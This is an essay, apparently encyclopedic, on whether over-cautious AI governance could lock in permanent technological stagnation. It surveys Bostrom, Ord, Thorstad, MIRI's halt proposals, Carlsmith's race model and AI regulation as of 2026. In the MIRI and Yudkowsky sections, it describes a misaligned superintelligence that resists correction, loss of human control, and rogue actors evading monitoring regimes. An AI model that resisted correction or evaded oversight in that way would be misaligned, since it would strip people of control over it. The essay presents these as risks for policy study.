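# Permanent technological stagnation as a risk of over-cautious AI governance

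## What permanent stagnation means and what limits on AI exist now

Permanent technological stagnation is a future in which humanity survives but never gains most of the capabilities that science and engineering could give it. Some philosophers who study the long-term future consider it almost as bad as extinction. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the concern is that governments might restrict AI to prevent a catastrophe, then be unable or unwilling to lift the restrictions, and so keep humanity from achieving most of its potential.

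In one hypothetical scenario, an AI system causes a serious accident in 2029, and the leading powers agree to stop training models more capable than those already in use. The agreement is a pause, a halt to development that is meant to be temporary. It has a sunset clause, which ends the agreement after two years unless the governments renew it. It also has an exit criterion, a stated condition for lifting the restriction: researchers must show that more capable systems will stay under human control. In 2031 researchers disagree about whether anyone has shown this, so the governments renew the agreement. Shortly before the next expiry date, inspectors find a hidden training run, and the governments renew again and lower the capability limit. This is the start of a regulatory ratchet, a process in which officials tighten rules after each scare and seldom loosen them.

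Meanwhile, the companies that built large models move into other businesses, and the engineers who knew how to train them retire. In 2069, the twentieth renewal passes without debate. No one expects the pause to end, although no government voted for a permanent ban. The pause has reached lock-in, meaning it has become very hard or impossible to reverse.

### Bostrom's four classes of existential risk

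Much of the vocabulary for this outcome comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity with premature extinction or with "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If that extinction or destruction happens, it is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants very unlike us would still count.

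His scheme depends on the idea of technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He expects that a mature civilization could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The four classes differ in whether humanity reaches maturity and what happens if it does.

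| Class | What happens | Kinds that Bostrom distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its value and that no one can put right | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization |
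| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good | None |

Unconsummated realization would include a rich world run by machines without conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. In ephemeral realization, things start well but then deteriorate.

Whether humanity has died out or stalled is a matter of fact, but calling an outcome a flawed realization requires a value judgment. Bostrom also doesn't define existential catastrophes as bad. He allows that one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Showing that a permanent AI ban would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense therefore doesn't show that adopting it would be a mistake, because that depends on what would have happened without the ban.

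Permanent stagnation can come about in three ways. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never rebuilds it. In recurrent collapse, it goes through a very long cycle of ruin and recovery. In plateauing, progress levels off without a collapse, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. A lasting ban on AI would be a form of plateauing. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which "a stable global regime blocks further technological change", an idea that goes back to his 2002 work.

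Bostrom did not present permanent stagnation as likely. He wrote that rapid modern change makes a plateau look less imminent, and that the longer the period considered, the more likely it is that the pattern ends in either technological maturity or collapse. A ban lasting a century would therefore still be far from permanent stagnation, which would require every later generation to keep the ban. To make the scenario hold, he had to suppose new means of control, such as ubiquitous surveillance and chemical control of people's minds, which might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Elsewhere in the paper, he argued that humanity may need global coordination and surveillance to survive some future invention that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. But he conceded in a note that coordination strong enough to watch everyone indefinitely would carry its own existential risks,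 including permanent stagnation. He thus raised the worry about over-cautious governance in the same paper in which he argued for prioritizing the prevention of existential catastrophe.

A ban on AI alone would less clearly amount to a plateau, because it blocks one field, while Bostrom's regime blocks technological change in general. His definition also counts a civilization as mature if it could develop and deploy each technology easily and quickly, even if it chooses not to. A society that had advanced very far by other means, and that could build superintelligence within a few years but preferred not to, might therefore count as mature. The ban would produce stagnation only if it prevented society from gaining the ability to build superintelligence, or if other technologies could not get near their maximum without AI.

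### Delay, foreclosure and two kinds of error

A technology is delayed if it comes later and foreclosed if it never comes. For example, putting off university for a year delays a student's degree, but letting a one-time scholarship lapse forecloses it if the student has no other way to pay.

Bostrom considers permanent stagnation far worse than a delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a mature civilization that started from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually use. He therefore calls a delay of several million years "brief" and thinks what matters is whether humanity ends up on a good path at all. This conclusion depends on his stated assumption that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive will see a fifty-year delay very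 differently, because most of those people would die before it ended. Their deaths would come from what the literature on timing calls background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than the AI whose launch is being considered.

Foreclosure also destroys option value, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. Bostrom gives this special weight because he thinks our present understanding of what is valuable may be confused, and a later, wiser humanity should be able to correct it. Both camps in the AI debate can use this argument, because a pause preserves the choice to build later as long as it ends, and launching a system that no one can switch off removes the choice not to have built it.

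A decision about whether to allow something can go wrong in two ways. An error of commission is allowing something that turns out to be harmful, as when a parent lets a child climb a rotten tree and the branch breaks. An error of omission is blocking, or failing to do, something that would have been beneficial, as when a parent who is afraid of water never lets a child learn to swim. Releasing an AI that kills people would be an error of commission, while withholding one that would have cured sick people would be an error of omission. A locked-in ban would make the error of omission permanent.

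### From disclosure duties to a treaty ban

A restriction is any legal limit on developing AI. The least strict is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to publish its safety plans or report accidents but otherwise lets it build what it likes. Licensing is stricter, since the developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. A timed wait requires the developer to let a fixed period pass before it releases a model or starts on the next. A moratorium stops a whole class of development, either for a term or until further notice. The strictest is a treaty ban, which does the same in every country that joins.

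Whether a limit on AI becomes permanent depends less on how strict it is than on who has to act before work can continue. A waiting period with a set length ends on its own. A moratorium with no end date lasts until there are enough votes to repeal it, and a treaty ban lasts until the parties amend it or a government accepts the consequences of leaving. Licensing is harder to classify. A regulator can turn a moderate-looking licensing law into a ban, without a legislative vote, by refusing every application.

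### The law at the end of 2026

No major power bans the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Existing rules are relatively light, with one disputed exception in the United States.

As of September 2026, the United States had no national AI law (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). President Trump has instead acted by executive order. His order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing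 mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 it had clearance for a broad release. The Center for American Progress describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the administration, but the free-market James Madison Institute is also worried. It warns that an executive branch that vets models before release could extract concessions from companies that need its approval.

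"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of those weeks, because the government decided when two companies could offer their products. It still had not published its framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October. Yet both interventions were short. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, less than three weeks after their withdrawal. This is weak evidence about how a legislated ban would end, because the administration that imposed these limits could drop them at will.

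Other American measures focus on openness and internal checks. In September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The latest step came in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) will hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

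Binding duties come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Analysts at Brookings interpret California's law as requiring disclosure instead of limiting capability. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to set up a task force to challenge them, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

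The European Union goes further in law. Its AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk and bans particular uses outright, such as manipulating people, but a company may still train a model of any size. The rules for general AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Meanwhile, European lawmakers eased part of the act by postponing the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills (2026) notes in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.

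China has no single AI statute, but its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees several regulations on the legality of data, the labelling of AI-generated content and the protection of minors. Mills reports that in 2026 the regulator punished apps for labelling violations and published a new safety framework that extends to AI agents and open-source models. The James Madison Institute points out that the state can also bar its citizens from using particular AI products, which puts China close to licensing for public release. These controls mainly restrict what reaches the public and what it contains, and leave companies free to build more capable models.

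People have proposed compulsory waits and pauses, but none of the three has enacted one, so the dispute over stagnation is about restrictions that governments might adopt and how those would work in practice. Some philosophers and technologists argue that a permanent ban on AI would be about as bad as extinction because it would destroy most of humanity's potential, and that any step toward such a ban is therefore dangerous. Advocates of a halt reply that building superintelligence too soon is by far the larger danger, because a later generation can lift a restriction but cannot undo an extinction. Others would accept a permanent halt, arguing that medicine, energy and the rest of human life can continue to improve while one field of technology stops.

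## The case that a locked-in ban would be as bad as extinction

The argument that a permanent ban on AI would be about as bad as extinction has several steps, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. Most of the value that humanity could ever create lies in a very long future, spread over many worlds.
2. Humanity can reach that future only by becoming technologically mature.
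3. It cannot become technologically mature without advanced AI.
4. A permanent ban on advanced AI would therefore lose nearly as much value as extinction would.
5. A ban that governments adopt as a precaution could become permanent.
6. Anyone who proposes a ban should therefore count the chance that it never ends as an existential risk, alongside the risk from AI itself.

A permanent ban would be just as bad whether bans become permanent often or rarely. The likelihood still matters for policy, because a disaster with almost no chance of happening is a poor reason to reject a precaution.

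### From world government to "permafrost"

The worry is older than the current debate about AI. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) used "crunch" for what he later called permanent stagnation, and "bang" for sudden extinction.

Bostrom thought a "misguided world government" could cause a crunch. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and makes itself safe from revolt. His model was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which most citizens are content. He also thought stagnation might not need a world government, since many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and progress has stopped or reversed in many places for long periods.

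Yet Bostrom judged a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. He wrote that he would look at crunches more closely if technological and economic development slowed substantially. At the time, he worried more about AI as a cause of extinction, and he listed badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six and expected much of the danger to come from new technology. But he denied that he was arguing against technology. Without it, he wrote, the accumulated risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would doom humanity, and people would never flourish as fully as they could. He blamed a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology. Ord also counted an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe,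 meaning that civilization survives but is locked into a form with little or no value. His position is compatible with limits, and his first chapter opens with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan in which the civilizations that survive "place limits on what may and what must not be done".

By 2023 Bostrom was worried about AI bans in particular. He told UnHerd, an online magazine, that it would be "tragic" if nobody ever developed advanced AI, because he thought all paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He feared a "permafrost" in which superintelligence never arrives. He said that people move in herds, and that AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, which might lead to something close to a permanent ban.

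The interview gives little support for less caution. Bostrom still called a permafrost unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and he said that concern should ideally be slightly higher than it was at the time. He objected to overshooting, for example by deciding to wait a thousand years, because he doubted that civilization would stay on track for that long. Concern about AI has grown since 2023, so his judgment then doesn't show whether there is now too much or too little.

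In lectures in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel argued that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a stagnant world state in return for safety. Bostrom's 2002 scenario lacked this motive, which might lead people to support such a state even if they shared no ideology. But fear of AI doesn't necessarily lead to a world government, and so far it has led only to separate national and state rules.

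A recent version of the argument is aimed at longtermists, who give great moral weight to effects on the far future. It compares extinction this century with a future in which humanity is too afraid of AI to build it. People then live on Earth at roughly today's level of welfare for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. Both futures achieve almost nothing compared with what was possible. On this view, longtermists should treat a pause as a risk too, since it makes stagnation more likely. This conclusion is modest, because a pause could still be the safer choice.

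### Why ten million years of delay can be worth 1 percent of safety

In 2003, Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement, in an argument known as astronomical waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimated that advanced technology could use each star to power 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. At those rates, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each century of delay loses that many lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

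Readers who doubt that a simulated person could have a life worth counting can use his lower figure, which assumes that each star supports ten billion biological humans. Even on that assumption, a one-second delay would eliminate more than ten trillion potential lives.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress. If the usable future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly over that time, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of the value. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point gains the same amount. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

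Ord's figures support the same conclusion. *The Precipice* estimates that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. At that rate, one percentage point of safety would be worth about 50 million years of delay.

Bostrom called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, he meant this for "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians", who add up wellbeing across all lives, whenever they occur, and value a 1 percent chance of a benefit at exactly one hundredth of the benefit. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the idea, adds that faster development would itself change the level of existential risk, because new technologies cause most of it. That effect would be far larger than any gain from reaching the stars sooner.

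By the same reasoning, permanently foreclosing technological progress could be far worse than delaying it. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, also by Ord, represents humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time, so that the total value of the future is the area under the curve. A delay moves the curve to the right and slightly reduces the total, whereas a permanent ban holds the curve near its present height, which removes nearly all of the area if the future could have been vast.

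At Ord's rate, a fifty-year pause would forfeit one hundred-millionth of humanity's potential, so even a tiny improvement in safety would justify it. But if the pause has a 1 percent chance of never ending, the expected loss rises to about 1 percent of humanity's potential, a million times the loss from the delay itself. For someone who reasons this way, whether a pause ends matters far more than how long it lasts.

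Pausing can still be the better choice even if lock-in is as bad as extinction. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe, that a pause would halve this, and that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Building now gives an 80 percent chance of a good future. Pausing gives 90 percent, multiplied by the chance that the pause ends, so it is better unless the chance of lock-in is above about 11 percent. If a pause would reduce the risk only from 20 percent to 19, a lock-in chance of little more than 1 percent would make pausing the worse choice. Treating lock-in as equivalent to extinction therefore limits how much lock-in risk a pause can justify, but the limit is high if the danger from AI is large and a pause would greatly reduce it.

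### Who loses if the future never comes

All of these calculations count the people who would never exist as losses. On a person-affecting view of ethics, our choices matter only for how they affect people who exist now or will exist anyway. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the 10³⁸ missing lives don't count as a loss.

Extinction and a ban then look very different. Extinction this year would kill everyone alive. In 2003 Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years of life for each of some six billion people, which he thought comparable to other great tragedies, such as poverty and disease. A permanent ban would kill nobody directly, but it would withhold whatever advanced AI might have done for people, possibly including cures for diseases that will kill many of them.

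Bostrom's reply depends on life extension. He thought there was at least a 1 percent chance that some people now alive would survive long enough to benefit from mature technology, perhaps by living for an enormously long time. If so, a ban would deprive existing people of a small chance of a vast benefit, and the loss may again be very large.

If a permanent ban is bad because it denies people now alive the benefits of advanced technology, a long delay would deny them those benefits just as surely, which is awkward for anyone who worries mainly about permanence. A person-affecting view can therefore support an argument for haste, but it gives no special reason to prefer a delay of a century to a permanent ban. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if "desirable" refers especially to people alive today, even a smooth transition to an advanced society eighty years from now would be a major existential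 risk, barring a breakthrough in life extension or widespread freezing of the dead for later revival. He left the ethical question open, and he returned to the interests of living people in his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

Other critics object to ranking stagnation with extinction at all. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this ranking belongs to a "techno-utopian" outlook that combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that becoming more than human would be valuable). They point out that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the near future in the same broad category as a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. They expect many people to find it strange to treat these as morally equal. They also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter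 of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular theory can still be true. They object to a small group using a contested theory to settle a question that affects everyone. This objection has some force against a government that would accept a serious risk of extinction for the sake of settling galaxies. It has less force against including the risk of stagnation among the harms of a ban, since a public debate could do that too.

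The essay *Existential risk is badly named* suggests discussing stagnation separately from extinction, because people with many different moral views have reason to fear extinction and collapse, whereas concern about a plateau depends much more on longtermism. This seems right, and separating the two would make disagreements about a ban easier to follow. Someone who opposes a ban because cancer patients need new treatments and someone who opposes it because it could keep humanity from settling distant galaxies will disagree about how long a pause may last.

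Bostrom argues that his conclusion does not depend on utilitarianism and holds on any view in which good things add up and do not lose value merely by coming later. These good things could include friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure. He also allows for some diminishing returns, as long as a significant part of what matters keeps adding up.

Many people will disagree with him about adding lives together. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity never leaves Earth. That is about a million times the number of people alive today, but a negligible fraction of 10³⁸. Anyone who just adds up lives should give up the Earthbound future for a gamble with a 99 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of filling the supercluster. Someone who refuses the gamble has to hold either that additional lives eventually matter less or that avoiding ruin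 deserves extra weight. On either view, a long and decent future on Earth may keep a large share of what is worth having, which would make a permanent ban much less bad than extinction.

### Whether there is a long future to lose

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem that applies even if every possible life counts in full. If civilization faces a high risk of catastrophe century after century, it probably won't last long enough to produce an astronomical amount of value.

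A future of billions of years requires the risk of existential catastrophe to fall very low and stay there. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and call it r. Humanity can then expect to survive (1 − r)/r further centuries. With Ord's estimate of one in six, that is five centuries. At 1 percent it is 99, which is still only about ten thousand years.

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an account of Thorstad's paper, the case for astronomical value depends on a "time of perils", in which risk is high for less than 50 centuries and then falls far below today's level. The case is stronger if each century is more valuable than the one before. Thorstad examines three arguments for expecting a time of perils and finds none convincing. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, which appears in Bostrom, Ord and Sagan, though nobody has stated it precisely.

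Thorstad questions how valuable it is to prevent extinction, but his point applies equally to the harm of a ban. If humanity was never likely to have a vast future, a ban would do less harm by preventing one.

Defenders can answer that advanced AI would end the dangerous period. In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said he would like AI to arrive before radical advances in biotechnology. If synthetic biology comes first, then nanotechnology, then AI, humanity has to survive three separate dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, he thought, it could deal with the other two.

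Suppose each of three technologies, including AI, carries a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Humanity then has about a 73 percent chance of surviving all three, but a 90 percent chance if AI comes first and removes the other dangers. This advantage disappears if developing AI sooner raises its risk above about 27 percent. Bostrom acknowledged that the real choice is more complicated because people need time to prepare for AI.

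If AI could make civilization safer, a ban might leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of technology. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six over the next century. If the risk stayed that high every century, civilization would have only about a 16 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. That figure is too pessimistic for a world with a ban, because Ord's estimate includes the danger from AI, most of which a successful ban would remove.

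This answer to Thorstad also makes the case against a ban depend on two claims about advanced AI, that it is necessary for reaching the stars and that it would make the following centuries far safer than any so far. Someone who doubts the second claim has much less reason to think that a ban would deprive humanity of a vast future.

### Whether a great future requires superintelligence

Technological maturity may require AI by definition, since Bostrom counts superintelligence among a mature civilization's capabilities. But under that definition, it is much less obvious that a long and excellent future requires maturity. A society might cure most diseases and settle other planets without being able to build superintelligence.

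The link can instead be treated as a prediction that, without advanced AI, people will never solve the scientific problems that stand between them and a great future. Bostrom stated such a view in a 2023 interview but gave no argument for it there. In the version addressed to longtermists, the reasons given are that machines may quickly do research that would take people millennia, and that settlements separated by light-years would almost certainly need autonomous systems to run them. Even so, the conclusion is only that a great future is so much less likely without AI that it is practically out of reach.

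A permanent ban should be judged by how much it lowers the probability of a vast future. If humanity has a 50 percent chance of such a future with AI and a 25 percent chance without it, a ban is half as bad as extinction, which reduces the chance to zero. For a totalist this is still an immense loss, but the two are equally bad only if the chance without AI is close to zero.

Natural disasters do not make a permanent ban on advanced AI as bad as extinction. Ord is right that a civilization without technology would eventually succumb to one, but a ban would leave most existing technology in place. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that humanity would have a good chance of deflecting a dangerous asteroid with a rocket and a nuclear bomb if someone detected it in time. He estimated that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years. Ord writes that the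 Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, so people without superintelligence would have a very long time to improve their defences and perhaps learn to leave the planet.

### How permanent a ban would have to be

Bostrom remarks that a plateau becomes less likely over longer periods, which is a serious objection to the idea that a ban would last forever. A single country that broke away and grew faster might eventually overtake the others. Over hundreds of thousands of years, even a very small yearly chance of repeal makes repeal almost certain.

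Defenders of the argument can reply that, to be as bad as extinction, a ban only has to last until something else destroys civilization, which is why Bostrom worried about a thousand-year wait. If people have a 50 percent chance of lifting the ban each century, and each century they keep it carries a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from another cause, the catastrophe comes before repeal in about 5 percent of cases. If the chance of lifting the ban is only 5 percent per century, the catastrophe comes first almost half the time.

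Even if the rest of the argument is right, a ban that people would probably lift within a century or two is therefore unlikely to be an existential catastrophe. To be nearly as bad as extinction, a ban would have to last for many centuries in a world that remained dangerous for other reasons.

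## The case for stopping now and resuming later

Many people who want to halt AI development agree with Bostrom that never building advanced AI would be a terrible loss, but disagree with him about which mistake humanity is more likely to make.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Yet in June 2022 MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote that its leadership thinks never building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual tasks, "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value. In comments after Bostrom's "permafrost" interview, collected in the blog post *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he wrote that the risk of overshooting is real but "far smaller than the risk of undershooting". His colleague Malo Bourgon told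 the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to have a superintelligence one day if people could steer it, because applied intelligence has produced almost all of the greatest gains in human welfare.

Bensinger counts both rushing to superintelligence and never building it as catastrophes. He considers it a much milder failure if society is over-cautious and takes far too long to build it. He expects some over-caution in any realistic future where humanity survives, since policymakers around the world won't respond perfectly to a fast-changing technical field.

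Taken literally, the MIRI leadership's view counts against a permanent ban even when the danger is very high. Suppose that never building advanced AI would forfeit 95 percent of the future's value, and that building it now carries a 90 percent chance of extinction. A permanent ban keeps 5 percent of the value, while building now keeps 10 percent on average. MIRI's case for a halt therefore depends on the halt being temporary, unless extinction is even closer to certain. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, by contrast, calls never building AI "far less tragic than everyone dying", and its author would choose a permanent ban even if the risk from building were far below 50 percent.

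The post traces the disagreement between Bostrom and Bensinger mainly to how hard each thinks it is to stop AI. Someone who doubts that governments can manage even a short pause has little reason to fear a permanent one. Bensinger also thinks AI is more dangerous. Bostrom finds it more plausible that a fearful consensus could last indefinitely, and he worries more about other disasters in the meantime.

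### Yudkowsky and Soares's global halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Developers create a modern AI by running an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can reliably read the system's goals from those numbers or set them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle solve "alignment", the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, but are nowhere close to doing so.

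Science usually advances by trial and error, which works because most failed experiments do limited damage. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals could prevent anyone from correcting it, so humanity might not get a second try. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to wait for clearer signs of danger. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book, adds that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban some research, because further breakthroughs could make it practically impossible to stop people from building superintelligence.

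A halt might be justified even if extinction is much less likely than its proponents believe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough. It cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how much a halt would reduce that danger.

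Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the ban to be permanent and doubt it could be. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer "No", because researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI, or a rogue group would get around the controls. They add that keeping humanity at its present level forever would probably require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. They hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars, and reject the claim that people must either accept the risks of AI or let civilization fade out on one planet.

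*Why would making humans smarter help?* favors using biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent. It compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real method of making gold from one that only seemed right. It also argues that people can get a hard problem right with little evidence, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity long before satellite clocks could confirm it. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own rationalizations and stop expecting plans to work when they won't. They would also start with ordinary human motives, which AI systems lack.

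Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether human enhancement would work and want humanity to pursue other approaches too. They also acknowledge that a group of enhanced people might seize power. Enhanced researchers would still need years or decades to solve alignment and could not win a race against companies building AI now, so Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to come first. They say people can support the halt while disagreeing about human enhancement.

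The plan needs a very long halt, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements, apply them to people and then wait for those people to do the research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, expects this to take more than a decade, even with AI's help in the biology. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect bans to weaken as AI becomes cheaper to build, so the research may be finished only after the halt has started to fail.

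### MIRI's plan for an off switch

The plan from MIRI's technical governance team depends less on any one way out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI and catalogue about 400 research questions. They rate each path on four dangers:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt, with the means to impose it built in advance | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
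| US government project racing for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival powers threatening to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who already favour a halt. Their main example of harmful lock-in is a stable global dictatorship. They list slower access to AI's benefits and the lack of a complete strategy among the drawbacks of a halt, but they do not rate the chance that a halt never ends.

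For now, they ask for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build one without deciding to use it, and might want it for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous systems from terrorists. If governments used it, they would first deal with any emergency, then impose a pause of months or years while preparing a longer moratorium.

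Barnett and Scher would keep the moratorium for as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". Governments could lift it once humanity had "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe. Meanwhile, people could use narrow AI in biology and medicine, and the list of permitted activities would grow as researchers learned more. An international project might also develop advanced AI slowly. But Barnett and Scher say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap to the confidence they require, and they leave most questions about what happens during the moratorium for later.

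A halt lasting centuries would come close to what Bostrom fears. Barnett and Scher plan for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it if alignment proved easier. This makes sense if leaders could end the halt early, but people who worry about lock-in doubt that they could.

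### Carlsmith's two-country race

Carlsmith defends restraint in a 2026 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that humanity could lose control if developers don't have enough of it before each new stage. He thinks opponents of restraint who accept that some realistic scenarios are this dangerous are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes", so that they can slow down if stronger evidence shows that they need to.

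A common objection is that rivals will race whatever anyone else does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whether or not the other cooperates, so both defect even though they would prefer mutual cooperation. Carlsmith argues that AI may be different and gives an example with two countries:

- If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction. Otherwise your country leads the world.
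- If your rival builds it first, there is a 60 percent chance of extinction. Otherwise your rival leads.
- If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10 percent, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the other two in value.

If you expect your rival to rush, you have reason to rush too, because building advanced AI first lowers the risk of extinction and gives your country the lead. But if your rival holds back, rushing raises that risk from 10 percent to 50 percent. Extinction would hurt you as much as your rival, so holding back can be in your interest even without a treaty to enforce it.

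Whether waiting is better than rushing depends on how much a government would dislike its rival leading the world. This example assigns a value of 1 to a world led by the government's own country, *v* to one led by its rival, and 0 to extinction. The shared outcome is halfway between the first two, at (1 + *v*)/2. Rushing while the rival waits is then worth 0.5 on average, and waiting as well is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Waiting is better if *v* is above about 0.11. Even a government that thought its rival's world order only a fifth as good as its own should therefore wait, provided it accepts Carlsmith's risk figures and expects its rival to wait too.

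The choice between racing and waiting resembles a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each will go after a hare alone if he expects the others to leave. Both racing and waiting can be stable outcomes, and each government's expectation that the other will race can help cause a race. But a government that dismisses the danger from AI may race no matter what its rival does. The stag hunt shows that cooperation is possible if both sides take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they will take it seriously.

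### Approval at each stage

Carlsmith mainly favors a system in which developers have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, rather than one long pause in which researchers make some progress before the race resumes as before. Some AI companies' responsible scaling policies similarly tie further development to safeguards. Regulators would have to decide whether the next step was safe enough, not whether alignment had been solved once and for all, and they could adjust the standard if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up.

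He prefers this partly because he doubts that governments could sustain a total halt for decades, since countries may leave and secret research is hard to detect. If restraint lasts only a few years, he wants researchers to spend that time studying real AI systems and using AI to speed up the work. He also thinks governments are more likely to adopt rules that include a way to approve new systems and allow harmless uses.

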